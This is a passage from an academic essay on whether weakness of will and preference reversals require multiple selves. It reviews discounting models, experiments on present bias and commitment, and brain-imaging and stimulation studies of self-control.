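A consistent person who is unsure of the future can produce the discount curve behind preference reversals, which look like the best evidence for successive selves. In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou considered an animal waiting for a reward that might vanish before the animal received it. If the risk of loss per unit of time, called the hazard rate λ, is constant and known, the reward survives a delay D with probability e^(−λD). Weighting the reward by this probability gives exponential discounting, which never reverses a preference.

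Now suppose that the animal doesn't know the hazard rate. It thinks low rates are more likely than high ones, with a probability density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), whose average is k. To find the reward's overall chance of surviving, it averages over all the possible rates from zero to infinity:

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λD) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + D) = 1/(1 + kD)

The result is Ainslie's hyperbola, which falls steeply at first because the risk may be high, and then flattens because a reward that survives a long delay was probably at low risk all along.

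An animal or a person who lowers her estimate of the risk as an offer survives will still not reverse her preference. Suppose that k is 1 per day and a stranger offers a woman a choice between 40 in seven days and 100 in nine. The only risk is that he will disappear and she will get neither. Today the two offers are worth 5 and 10 to her. If he is still there on the seventh day, that is some evidence that he is reliable, and her average estimate of the hazard rate drops from 1 to 1/8 per day. The 100 is still two days away and is now worth 100/(1 + 2/8), or 80, so she prefers it to the 40 by two to one, just as she did a week earlier. Ainslie's chooser, whose k stays at 1, would value it at 33.3 and take the 40.

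A person may therefore be consistent even if she says on a single day that she prefers $10 now to $11 tomorrow, but $11 in 101 days to $10 in 100 days. To find out whether she reverses her preference, an experimenter has to wait and ask her again.

Uncertainty can also make a person less patient while she waits. In The Brains Blog roundtable, Heinzelmann observes that simple discounting can't explain why a child decides to wait for a second marshmallow and then gives up, since the second marshmallow gets closer the whole time. But the child doesn't know when the experimenter will come back. If she expects him in either five minutes or an hour, then after six minutes she knows she has most of an hour left, so she can lose patience without any change in her taste for marshmallows.

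In 2017, Xavier Gabaix and Laibson derived the hyperbola from the noisy forecasts of a perfectly patient person. She can only estimate how good a future event will be, and her estimates get noisier the further ahead she looks. She therefore gives more distant estimates less weight and relies more on what such events are usually worth. If events are worth zero on average and the variance of the noise is proportional to the delay, she multiplies her estimate by 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days and k is the variance of the noise at one day divided by the variance of the true values. If those variances are equal, she will on average treat an event worth 100 in two days as worth 33.3, as an impatient person with the same discount curve would.

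*It will be worth it, in the end* (2026) criticises hyperbolic theories on related grounds, arguing that they assume people know their future utilities, when even a skilled stock analyst has to estimate a company's future dividends. If poor forecasting explains impatience, people should seem more patient about things they understand well, and should not want to bind themselves. The person Gabaix and Laibson describe reverses her preferences as events come closer, but she would rather leave the decision open because she expects her later judgement to be better informed. The woman who puts her alarm across the room, by contrast, binds herself because she does not trust her six o'clock judgement.

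### Effort as a price

Gul and Pesendorfer don't say what the cost of self-control consists of. In 2013 the neuroscientists Amitai Shenhav, Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen suggested that the brain chooses the level of mental effort with the highest "expected value of control". To calculate this, the brain multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability at a given level of effort, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of that effort. They think that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, performs this calculation.

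Suppose that the woman is trying to write a page of her thesis, which is worth 10 to her. With no special effort, she has a 40 per cent chance of finishing it. Moderate effort costs 2 and raises the chance to 70 per cent, and intense effort costs 4 and raises it to 80 per cent. Multiplying the page's value by the chance of finishing and subtracting the cost of effort gives 4, 5 and 4 for the three levels, so she makes a moderate effort. If a deadline makes the page worth 30, the results are 12, 19 and 20, so she makes an intense effort. She could have made an intense effort before the deadline, but did not think the higher chance of finishing was worth the extra effort.

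Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in the same year that this cost is an opportunity cost. A person can use her working memory and attention for only a few things at once, so writing a page takes up capacity she could use for something else. On this theory, the feeling of effort signals how valuable that alternative is. The same page should therefore feel harder to write when her phone is on the desk, even if she hasn't used up any store of willpower.

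Elliot Berkman and colleagues argued in 2017 that self-control is an ordinary choice. On their account, the woman gives each option a value that combines its pleasures, its effort, its later benefits and how well it fits her idea of who she is, then chooses the option with the highest value. This assumes that the brain can put such different things on a common scale. If they are right, she could improve her self-control by making work more attractive, for instance by thinking of herself as a writer, without having to strengthen a special faculty for suppressing desire.

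These theories are compatible with most of the mechanisms that animal researchers have found. The brain may contain habits, reflexes and plans that favor different actions, while a single valuation determines how much effort goes into overruling them. A person with such a brain is still a maximizer, but a person with Haas's arbiter, which selects by reliability instead of value, need not be one.

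A theory can explain any behaviour by appealing to a cost that nobody can measure separately. If the woman watches television, a theorist can always say that the cost of writing must have been too high. In 2013, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking people to choose between memory tasks that differed in difficulty and pay. People accepted less money to do an easier task, and the amount they gave up provides a measure of the cost of effort that doesn't depend on seeing anyone give in to temptation.

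Strict akrasia is harder to explain this way. In Berkman and colleagues' account, the thought that she ought to write can add to the value of writing, and other considerations can outweigh it. But a judgement about what is best, all things considered, is supposed to have taken those considerations into account already. The theory can explain why she doesn't write, but not why she still thinks she should.

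### When the judgement moves

Levy answers that she often no longer thinks so. He adopts Holton's term "judgement shift" for a change of mind under temptation and proposes a mechanism based on how the brain's dopamine system learns to predict rewards. Dopamine cells respond strongly to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a signal reliably precedes the reward, they respond to the signal instead. Addictive drugs disrupt this process by raising dopamine directly. The drug still produces a surge however well the addict predicts it, so her brain registers it as better than expected and increases its response to the signal.

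When a recovering addict meets such a signal, her brain registers a large prediction error, a gap between what she experiences and what she expected, because she had been treating the world as one in which she doesn't take the drug. In Levy's view, the brain works to reduce such errors, and can do so by acting, thinking differently or revising its picture of the world. Sometimes the easiest revision is to conclude that taking the drug is right after all. She then finds an excuse, such as having had a trying day, and by the time she takes the drug she is no longer acting against her judgement.

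Levy thinks a weaker form of the same process might explain ordinary temptation, though he calls this extension doubly speculative because the evidence does not settle even the case of addiction. He bases the mechanism on addicts, but on Holton's view it fits them worst, because they often act against a judgement they still hold. Asking addicts what they think at the time may not resolve this disagreement, because Levy doubts that people can reliably tell what their own best judgement is.

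If Levy is right, the woman needs to protect her judgement more than enforce it. She can keep signals of reward out of sight, or she can build up a record of resisting that makes giving in seem out of character. Such a record is hard to start, since at first she has to resist without its help. Keeping signals out of sight depends on how much control she has over her surroundings. Levy argues that blaming customers for buying sweets near the till ignores the shops' decision to put them there.

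Judgement shift needs only one self, who believes one thing before meeting the signal and another afterwards. It differs from a reasonable change of mind because the smoker learns nothing new about whether smoking is good for her when she sees a cigarette. Levy thinks judgement shift is one of several mechanisms that produce what people call weakness of will, and that introspection is unlikely to reveal which one is at work.

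### The case against inner parties, and the replies

Critics of intrapersonal-conflict models question what is gained by dividing a person into several parties. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue that in finite settings their model covers all the behaviour that changing preferences can produce, and also allows people to resist temptation successfully. Games between successive selves often have more than one solution, so the theory may not predict what a person will do. In a 2020 review, the philosopher James Grayot argued that two-process models are popular in economics more because they offer a convenient story about anomalies than because they successfully describe how people decide.

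Multiple-self models also have a problem with welfare. Suppose someone removes the burger from the menu. If the morning self and the lunchtime self are separate parties, one gains and the other loses, and the theory gives no way to tell whether the woman is better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, she has a single self and is clearly better off.

Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, uses an example from Schelling that suggests this clarity may be false. In a film of *Moby Dick*, the crew hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. He begs them to stop, but afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling thought that Ahab's later gratitude doesn't settle which of his wishes should count, because by then he is no longer in pain. A theory that gives Ahab one ranking has already assumed an answer.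 Ostapiuk also complains that traditional economics rules out weakness of will by definition, so no observation could show that it occurs.

Embrey disputes the claim that one self is the simpler assumption. A single-self theory of temptation still has to include both pleasure now and harm later, and it assumes a formula for trading one against the other, often without justification. He adds that models that predict the same choices can describe different processes. Someone may eat a burger because she gives the future little weight, or because she never considered it. Better information about the harm might change her choice in the first case, but it would do little in the second unless something prompted her to think about the harm.

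Krügel and Uhl (2023) give the most direct reply in *The behavioral economics of dynamically inconsistent behavior*. They argue that economists already take sides between a person's selves, sometimes favouring the earlier self and sometimes the later one. When someone plans to get up early and then sleeps in, economists usually treat the plan as her true preference and sleeping in as a bias. When someone who has just eaten orders an apple for next week but then wants chocolate, they treat the later preference as true and say that she mispredicted her hunger. An outside observer can rarely tell which description fits, so an economist can justify almost any intervention by choosing the description that supports it.

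Krügel and Uhl suggest that the person who ordered the apple may have predicted her hunger correctly and disapproved of what it would make her want. They cite a 2008 experiment in which Michael Sayette and colleagues asked smokers how much money they would need to put off smoking for five minutes at a later session, when they would have gone at least twelve hours without nicotine. Smokers who had recently smoked asked for less than those who were craving a cigarette, and raised the amount more when that session came. Yet they predicted how strong their later urge would be about as well as the others did. It looks as if they knew how they would feel and did not want to give that feeling much weight. Misprediction is also an odd explanation for repeated mistakes, since people would have to forget each time how the last one turned out.

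If this reading is right, it counts against a single utility function. The smokers were all pricing the same five minutes of craving, but the price depended on how they felt when they set it. Unless they misjudged the craving, no fixed ranking of outcomes fits both answers. Sayette and colleagues did not let the smokers bind themselves to their first price, so nobody knows whether they would have wanted to. In an experiment on getting up early, Krügel and Uhl found that rested and unrested selves disagreed about the value of sleep, and that the passage of time could not explain the disagreement. They know of no other study that has tried to separate the effect of a person's state from the effect of time.

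## Whether preferences reverse as time passes, and whether people expect it

Suppose the woman with the thesis learns nothing new between setting her alarm at eleven and hearing it at six. Ainslie and the beta-delta economists still expect her to prefer sleep at six, because sleep has become immediate. Fudenberg and Levine may also expect her to give in, but because it takes effort to resist a bed she is lying in. If she discounted the future only because it is uncertain, she would keep to her plan. Most experimenters have asked people for their preferences only once, but testing these predictions requires asking the same person twice.

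### Why asking once is not enough

In 1995 Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered people a choice between a smaller payment and a larger one four weeks later. When the smaller payment was immediate, 82 per cent preferred it, but when it was 26 weeks away, only 37 per cent did. Read, Frederick and Airoldi (2012) explain in *Four days later in Cincinnati* that such results don't show that people will change their minds as a payment gets closer, though many researchers have drawn that conclusion. A teenage boy whose girlfriend has a birthday in three weeks might prefer $100 now to $110 in four weeks, since the larger sum would come too late for a present. He might also prefer $110 in 30 weeks to $100 in 26. After 26 weeks, the birthday will be long past and he will have no reason to switch to the $100. Doubt about whether delayed payments will arrive can produce the same pair of answers.

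The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone can give perfectly regular answers on one day and still change her mind later. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that researchers had tended to run together:

- Stationarity: on a given day, adding the same delay to both rewards doesn't change her choice.
- Time invariance: she makes the same choice on a later day if both rewards are as far away as they were on the earlier day.
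- Time consistency: she ranks two rewards with fixed dates the same way whenever someone asks her.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose a student wants at least $103 next week to give up $100 today, and at least $103 in five weeks to give up $100 in four. Her preferences are stationary. If she wants $107 to wait the extra week when the fourth week comes, she is inconsistent, though her answers on the first day gave no sign of it. Hyperbolic and beta-delta theories assume time invariance, since they give a person the same discount curve throughout her life. They therefore have to attribute every inconsistency to a failure of stationarity.

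Halevy tested whether preferences reverse over time with first-year economics students in Vancouver, who could easily collect delayed payments because they attended the same class every week. They chose between $100 and various sums a week later, first when the $100 was available immediately and then when it was available in four weeks. Four weeks later they made the second set of choices again. Of 117 students, 48 per cent gave the same answer both times. Among the other 61, 37 had become less patient and 24 more patient, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

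Only three of the 117 fitted the textbook pattern of present bias exactly. On the first day they were less patient about immediate payments than distant ones, and when the distant payments became immediate, they were just as impatient about those. In a second experiment, five of 59 students fitted the pattern. People filling in lists of choices are unlikely to match a pattern exactly, but neither number changed when Halevy ignored differences of a dollar. Of the 37 students who became less patient, 18 had at some point refused to wait for any sum on the list, which suggests that they were short of cash. A person with a single self would also become less patient when short of cash.

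### Pigeons that reverse and pigeons that commit themselves

Experiments on animals give clearer results. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) let six hungry pigeons choose between two keys. Pecking one gave two seconds' access to food, and pecking the other gave four seconds' access that began four seconds later. When the smaller meal was almost immediate, all six preferred it. As the experimenters added the same delay to both meals, up to 12 seconds, every bird switched to the larger one. When they removed the delay, four birds went back to the smaller meal and two stayed with the larger.

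Strictly, these birds were not changing their minds either, since each peck was final and the different delays came in different sessions. But the experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, and a bird that chose the larger meal always got it. Uncertainty about getting the meal is therefore a strained explanation for their choices, unless the birds evolved to treat delayed food as uncertain whatever their experience.

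Ainslie had already found better evidence of a conflict over time in 1974. His pigeons could peck a key for a small immediate meal or refrain and get a larger one later, and most pecked the key on more than 95 per cent of trials. He then offered them a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it stopped the key for the small meal from appearing. Three of the ten birds regularly pecked this earlier key, but not when pecking it had no effect on what came next.

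An animal that merely revised its estimates would have no use for such a key. The successive-self explanation is that the bird prefers the larger meal early in the trial and uses the key while that preference lasts. But pigeons also find it hard not to peck a lit key that predicts food, even when pecking loses them the food. The three birds that learned to use the key may have been avoiding this reflex rather than a later preference for the small meal. The result would then fit a theory of competing controllers equally well. Seven of the ten birds never learned to use the key, so a reversal can recur for months without producing any precaution against it.

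### Why money is a poor test

Read and colleagues ran two longitudinal experiments. In one, 128 people chose on four successive Tuesdays between options such as £21 or £22 a week later. In the other, 201 Americans chose between a $20 gift certificate in three weeks and a $21 certificate in five. Three weeks later they were unexpectedly allowed to choose again, with the $20 certificate now available immediately. A researcher was always available to email it within the hour.

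The table compares their results with three earlier experiments in which people could revise a choice. George Ainslie and Varda Haendel tested patients in a substance abuse programme, and Serdar Sayman and Ayse Öncüler tested business students. In Read and van Leeuwen's study of hunger, people chose between fruit and a tempting but unhealthy snack. Some people appear in the table more than once.

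| Experiment | Reward | Switches to the sooner or more tempting option | Switches the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ainslie and Haendel | Money | 26 | 4 |
| Sayman and Öncüler | Money | 29 | 66 |
| Read and colleagues, first experiment | Money or gift certificates | 44 | 42 |
| Read and colleagues, second experiment | Gift certificates | 19 | 20 |
| Read and van Leeuwen | Snacks | 70 | 5 |

Read and colleagues suspect that the two results for money were lopsided because participants talked to one another. Recovering addicts talking on a Friday may have persuaded one another to have cash for the weekend, while business students discussing a class exercise may have persuaded one another to take the better return. The subjects in Read and colleagues' own study chose alone. Several who switched to the sooner certificate mentioned something they had not foreseen, such as a husband's birthday.

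People do change their minds about money, but often not in the direction that a steep discount curve predicts. *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2025) found a similar result in a nationally representative sample of adults. At the population level, the data were compatible with a constant discount rate but not with stable preferences or consistent choices. This is hard to reconcile with hyperbolic theories, or with a one-self theory in which nothing about the self changes.

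Money may be the wrong reward for testing whether preferences reverse. People can take $20 today and spend it later, or wait for $21 and buy lunch today with other money. If they can borrow and save, their choice should depend on interest rates, not on how much they want things now. Theories of temptation are about consumption, so they predict that reversals will be clearest for snacks, as they are in the table.

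### Work, food and new information

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) used work because people can't save or borrow it as they can money. Over seven weeks, students at Berkeley transcribed blurry lines of meaningless Greek and played short games of Tetris. In the first week they divided the tasks between the second and third weeks, at several exchange rates between the two, and in the second week they divided them again. One randomly chosen decision determined what they had to do. Everyone who finished received $100 at the end, so putting work off didn't delay the pay.

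The 80 students in the main analysis first assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to the second week, then cut this to 24.1 when that week came. The estimate of β, the factor by which people discount everything that isn't happening now, was 0.89 for work. For money it was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which choices the researchers counted. Students' bias about work was almost uncorrelated with their bias about money (−0.05). If β were a fixed feature of how a person values things, the bias should appear in both.

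Halevy thinks the design may explain the difference, because the students made their first decisions about work in the laboratory and the later ones online. The random draw may also have hidden part of the bias, because no choice was certain to count. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks across two weeks, and found far more present bias when the immediate consequence was certain.

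A more general objection is that people learn things while they wait. In 1984 Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that many women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds during labour, and researchers have often cited this as a case of hyperbolic discounting. But almost all of the women who changed their minds were having a first child, as Read and colleagues point out, so they may just have learned how much labour hurt.

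New information can explain even a change of mind that happens nearly every time. Suppose that on nine days out of ten a woman finds chocolate better than an apple by 1 unit, and that on the tenth she feels sick and finds it worse by 20. If she has to order a week ahead, without knowing which kind of day it will be, she should order the apple. If she can choose again on the day, she will switch to chocolate nine times out of ten, even though her preferences haven't changed.

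Strack and Taubinsky (2026) prove a general result of this kind for single-peaked preferences, in which a person likes options less the further they are from her favourite. Revised choices rule out a consistent person only if, for some pair of options, the later ranking is always the reverse of the earlier one. Experiments rarely find such a uniform reversal, and even in the snack study some people kept to the fruit. Strack and Taubinsky add that an experimenter who can put a price on the options can detect inconsistency. In the example, if the woman is consistent, her valuations of chocolate over an apple should average −1.1 across the ten days, the valuation she would have given a week before. A higher average would show that she is inconsistent.

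Augenblick and colleagues can partly answer this objection. Their students did ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so they knew how tedious the work was, and the different rates of exchange let the researchers check whether the work had come to seem harder. Their result is good evidence that something besides information shifts choices towards the present, though the shift is modest.

### How large present bias is

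Two teams have pooled estimates of β, the present-bias parameter, across studies. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates from 28 articles, all from experiments in which participants divided a budget between dates. They found present bias on average, with large differences between studies and a modest tendency to over-report it. Estimates varied most with the type of reward, but this difference shrank after they corrected for selective reporting.

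*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies. After a similar correction, the estimate of β was 0.938 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards it was 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857), with no sign of selective reporting. The estimate for work fell between those for money and for rewards such as food.

This ordering fits the dual-self theories, in which the pull of the present depends on what is being offered. Read and colleagues give the example of frying bacon. The smell makes people want it, and in ordinary life the smell and the chance to eat nearly always come together, so an effect of the stimulus can be mistaken for an effect of time. But appetite can't be the whole explanation, because people also put off transcribing Greek, which involves no appetite.

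A β of 0.75 is also a much milder bias than the 0.5 in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of a student who must miss one of four weekly films to write a report. At 0.75, she would write the report on the first Saturday, because missing a film worth 3 now is better than missing one worth 5 next week, which she discounts to 3.75. If she instead had a ticket to only one film, she would wait for the best one. She would make the same choices whether or not she foresaw her bias. Serious procrastination in this example requires a β below 0.6, so the average person's bias is too weak to produce it. However, some people may have much stronger biases than average, and a small bias can still matter when two options are nearly equal.

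The average for money may also depend on who takes part. In a longitudinal study of Chinese students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that subjects took 7 per cent more money and 4.2 per cent more food on the sooner date when they decided on that day instead of in advance. The researchers suggest that some experiments find no bias about money because their subjects are too well off to have much trouble with self-control.

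### What people expect of themselves

For selves to deal strategically with one another, each must forecast what the others will do. Augenblick and Matthew Rabin tested such forecasts in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*. Over seven weeks, 100 people said how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, immediately and on later dates, and predicted what they would choose when those dates arrived. They wanted 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when the work was immediate than for any future date, which implies a β of 0.83. But they foresaw only 9 to 18 per cent of this bias, which is equivalent to expecting a β of about 0.97 or 0.98.

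This is close to O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive person, and it counts against models in which every self knows exactly what the next will do. Ainslie's model requires less foresight, because the chooser only has to be unsure whether she will hold out and to treat today's choice as evidence of whether she will. But someone who is nearly sure that she will work hard next week has little reason to think that one lazy afternoon puts the week at risk. Ainslie could reply that people don't have a history of failure with transcription, as they do with cigarettes or drink.

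The same people wanted 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when asked just after working than just before. Tiredness also changed how much work they wanted to do on other days, when they would be rested. This is an empathy gap of the kind Loewenstein described, and it can be explained without discounting.

Gibson, an economist at Williams College, tested how people respond to information about their past choices. The results rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and are consistent with optimism. An optimist who thinks next week will be easier plans to do more then, and cuts the plan when the week turns out like any other. She has one set of preferences and a mistaken belief, and showing her what she did last time may help her.

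### Who pays for commitment

A sophisticated successive self should be willing to give something up to restrict a later one. So should Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self and Gul and Pesendorfer's diner, because both gain when a temptation is removed, even if they would have resisted it. Demand for commitment therefore can't show whether a person has two selves or one. But it counts against the view that people revise their plans only because they have learned something, since such a person would want to keep her options open.

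In the fourth week of their experiment, Augenblick and colleagues offered to raise the chance that a student's earlier decision would count, from 10 per cent to 90 per cent. When this was free, 59 per cent accepted. When it cost 25 cents, 91 per cent refused, and when refusing cost 25 cents, 90 per cent accepted. The choices made when the offer was free weren't merely random, although 59 per cent is close to what coin tosses would give, since those who accepted had shown an average β of 0.84 in the earlier weeks, against 0.97 for the others.

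Outside the laboratory, people restrict their own future choices even when doing so has disadvantages. Ainslie mentions shoppers who buy tempting goods in small packets although large ones are cheaper, and people who arrange deadlines for unpleasant medical tests. In a 2002 study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch let the students in one class choose their own binding deadlines for three papers. Many chose early deadlines, although they could have made all three papers due on the last day. The class still did worse than one that was given evenly spaced deadlines, which suggests that the students expected to procrastinate but underestimated how much.

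Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered bank customers in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and a little over a quarter opened one. Women who had shown present bias in hypothetical choices were more likely to open one. Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers the deposit account that pays out only after a nicotine test, and 11 per cent signed up. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test six months later by about 3 percentage points. Supreet Kaur, Michael Kremer and Sendhil Mullainathan offered workers a scheme that paid the usual rate if they met a target they had set themselves and a lower rate if they missed it. The scheme could only lower their pay, yet they accepted it 35 per cent of the time, with targets of about a sixth of average output.

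In 2015 Laibson asked why people with present bias commit themselves so rarely. Part of the answer is that commitment takes away flexibility. Suppose that getting up at six o'clock causes the woman 8 units of discomfort and brings her 10 units of benefit later. With β at 0.75, she values that benefit at only 7.5 when six o'clock comes, so she stays in bed, although the night before she thought getting up was better by 2. On one morning in ten she is ill, and getting up would cause her 40 units of discomfort. A device that forced her out of bed every day would leave her better off by 2 on each of the other nine mornings and worse off by 30 on the tenth. She should refuse it, even if she knows that she will otherwise oversleep every day. An alarm across the room is better because she can turn it off and go back to bed when she is ill.

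Some of the demand for commitment that experimenters find may be a mistake. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered more than 1,200 gym members contracts that penalised them for going too seldom, and others that penalised them for going too often. About half of those who accepted the first kind accepted the second kind too. Hardly anyone can need both, so many of them were probably confused, or agreeing to whatever the experimenter proposed. Accepting a contract also had little to do with how present-biased a member was. Confusion or compliance is a less convincing explanation of the smokers, who had to keep putting their own money into the account for months.

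Carrera and colleagues also found that making gym members more aware of their own inconsistency reduced their demand for commitment. This can fit a theory of sophisticated selves, even though the theory seems to predict the opposite, because a penalty helps only if it is large enough to change what the later self does. A member who learns how often she skips the gym may realise that she would still skip it and have to pay the penalty too.

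## Whether the brain has one system of valuation or several

Models with one self and models with two can usually both explain why a student puts off transcribing Greek or a dieter switches from an apple to chocolate. Researchers might be able to decide between the models if brain measurements showed two systems valuing the same reward differently. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen thought they had found two such systems, and other researchers soon tested their conclusion.

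### An immediate reward in the scanner

McClure and colleagues asked 14 people to choose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one that came at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40. The smaller sum was available that day in some choices and after two weeks or a month in others. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and paid the chosen sum. They recorded brain activity during the choices with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen.

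Several brain areas were more active when a choice included money available that day, mainly the ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum), the medial prefrontal cortex (on the midline at the front of the brain) and the posterior cingulate cortex (further back on the midline). The lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and parts of the parietal cortex were about equally active whatever the delay, but more active when the choice was difficult. When people turned down money that day for a larger sum later, this second group was more active than the first. When they took the money that day, the two groups were about equally active.

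McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system competes with a patient one. They matched the impatient system to β, the beta-delta model's penalty on anything that isn't immediate, and the patient system to δ, the model's steady discount.

Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007) object in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity* that a single system would produce much the same scans. Suppose someone discounts money hyperbolically, with k at 0.25 per week. To her, $20 is worth $20 if paid today, about $13.30 if paid in two weeks and $10 if paid in four. A brain area that registered these values would be most active when the money was immediate, even though one formula produced all of them.

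McClure and colleagues had tried to rule out this possibility by removing the effect of each choice's value from their data, and their result remained. But they calculated value with a constant discount rate of 7.5 per cent a week, which makes $20 in two weeks worth about $17. To the woman in the example it is worth only $13.30, so the correction would leave part of the drop unexplained, and that part would look like a special response to immediacy.

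### One curve for each person

A better test of the two-system theory is to measure how steeply a person discounts delayed rewards, then look for a brain area that discounts them more steeply than she does, or for two areas that discount them at different rates. Glimcher and colleagues had ten people each make 576 to 720 choices between $20 at once and a larger sum six hours to six months later. They loaded the money onto debit cards on the date it was due, so a delayed payment was no harder to collect than an immediate one.

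The most and least patient of the ten participants differed more than tenfold in how steeply they discounted delayed rewards. In each person, activity in the three main areas that McClure and colleagues had thought favored immediate rewards, including the striatum, followed that person's own discount curve. No area followed a curve steeper or shallower than the person's own. *Pubertal testosterone correlates with adolescent impatience and dorsal striatal activity* provides further evidence against the view that the striatum favors immediate rewards, since part of the ventral striatum was more active when participants chose the later, larger reward.

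Glimcher and colleagues then repeated the experiment with new subjects, adding 60 days to both payments in some choices. A hyperbola measured from the present, like the beta-delta model, predicts that people will be more patient when both payments are delayed. But each subject discounted just as steeply from day 60 as from today, and seemed to want the money as soon as possible in either case. Kable and Glimcher (2010), in *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, conclude that value declines hyperbolically from the soonest reward on offer, and that people needn't reverse their preferences as hyperbolic theories predict. This conflicts with Keren and Roelofsma's finding that far fewer people chose the smaller payment when both were 26 weeks further away, so the effect may depend on how researchers present the choices.

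The scans from these choices also fit one system better than two. When no immediate reward was available, the same areas still tracked the value of the delayed payments, though their overall activity was lower. An area that served only immediate rewards should not have responded to these payments.

However, a person with a single valuation system is not necessarily a maximizer. Suppose that a woman who follows the as-soon-as-possible rule, with k at 0.25 per week, can have $20 in eight weeks or $28 in ten. Measured from the eighth week, these are worth 20 and 18.7, so she takes the $20. If someone also offers her $5 today, she measures from today, and the $20, $28 and $5 are worth 6.7, 8 and 5. She now takes the $28. An offer she turns down has changed her choice between the other two, which can't happen if a fixed utility function ranks the payments. Glimcher and colleagues offered only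 two options at a time, so whether people do this is unknown. It would not be surprising given the mechanism they propose, in which the parietal cortex divides the signal for each option by a weighted sum of the signals for all the options, so that each option affects the signals for the others.

All these experiments used money, for which average present bias is slight. They also involved deliberate choices between stated amounts, which leave little room for Pavlovian or habitual control. They are evidence against the brain having two deliberate valuation systems with different discount rates, but not against a conflict like the pigeon's, between what it has learned and its involuntary pecking.

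### Dieters and the control of value

If the brain has only one value signal, we still need to explain how people resist temptation. For *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009) scanned 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 foods separately for taste and health. For each dieter, the researchers then picked one food she had rated neutral on both and asked her to choose between it and each of the others. She ate the food she had chosen on one of these trials.

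Nineteen of the dieters usually refused food they found tasty but unhealthy, while the other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, rose with how much the person wanted the food. This activity reflected both health and taste in the first group but only taste in the second. The left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the brain's outer side, was more active when dieters in either group resisted a tempting food than when they gave in.

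Hare and colleagues conclude that the dorsolateral region brings health into a value signal that would otherwise reflect mainly taste. During choice, they found only an indirect link between this region and the one carrying the value signal, through a neighbouring part of the prefrontal cortex. If the dorsolateral region had its own ranking, with salad above cake, its activity should have followed the health ratings, but it did not.

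They agree with Kable and Glimcher that one signal drives choice, and with McClure and colleagues that the lateral prefrontal cortex is important for self-control. However, the difference between the groups is limited evidence because the researchers had sorted the dieters by whether health affected their choices. Any signal that tracked what the dieters wanted would therefore include health in one group and not in the other. The activity on successful trials is better evidence, but it is only correlational.

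The second group of dieters had rated the foods' healthiness themselves, so they hadn't overlooked it. Socrates's account would apply only if they had misjudged the food, but they seem to have judged it correctly and given that judgement no weight. Whether they were akratic depends on what they thought they should eat when they chose, and the researchers didn't ask them that.

### Disrupting the lateral prefrontal cortex

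Stimulation experiments can test whether a brain area causes a choice or is merely active during it. In 2010 Bernd Figner and colleagues used repeated magnetic pulses through the skull to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. According to Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*, some participants received pulses on the left, others on the right and others a sham treatment. They then chose between payments such as $20 today and $30 in two weeks. Those who received pulses on the left chose the smaller, sooner reward more often than the other two groups. When both payments were in the future, such as $20 in two weeks or $30 in four, the groups hardly differed.

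The second result is hard to reconcile with McClure and colleagues' account of the patient system. They favoured the idea that the lateral prefrontal and parietal areas represent future benefits, partly because these areas were active even when both payments were distant and there was no immediate payment to resist. But if the left lateral prefrontal cortex represents future benefits, disrupting it should also have affected choices between two future payments, and it did not. Figner's result fits better with the idea that this area restrains an impulse towards immediate money.

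Disrupting the prefrontal cortex did not change how people valued immediate and delayed rewards when they judged them outside a choice. Hare and colleagues, who think the prefrontal cortex acts on the value signal, could reconcile this result with their theory by saying that it does so only when a choice calls for restraint. Whether or not they are right, Figner's participants came closer to akrasia than anyone in the scanning studies, because their choices changed while their valuations stayed the same. But rating how good a reward is differs from judging that, all things considered, one ought to wait for it.

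Neither experiment identifies a second agent with its own preferences. The dorsolateral region in Hare's experiment does not appear to rank foods, and Figner's disruption removed a restraint without showing what preferences, if any, the restraining region encodes. Patience also depends on other regions. *The right temporoparietal junction enables delay of gratification* reports that this area, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, seems to help people wait by focusing their attention on their own future outcomes. If every region that helped someone wait counted as a self, she would have separate selves for planning, imagining next month and remembering her diet, even though a single chooser would also need these abilities.

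### A common currency and its critics

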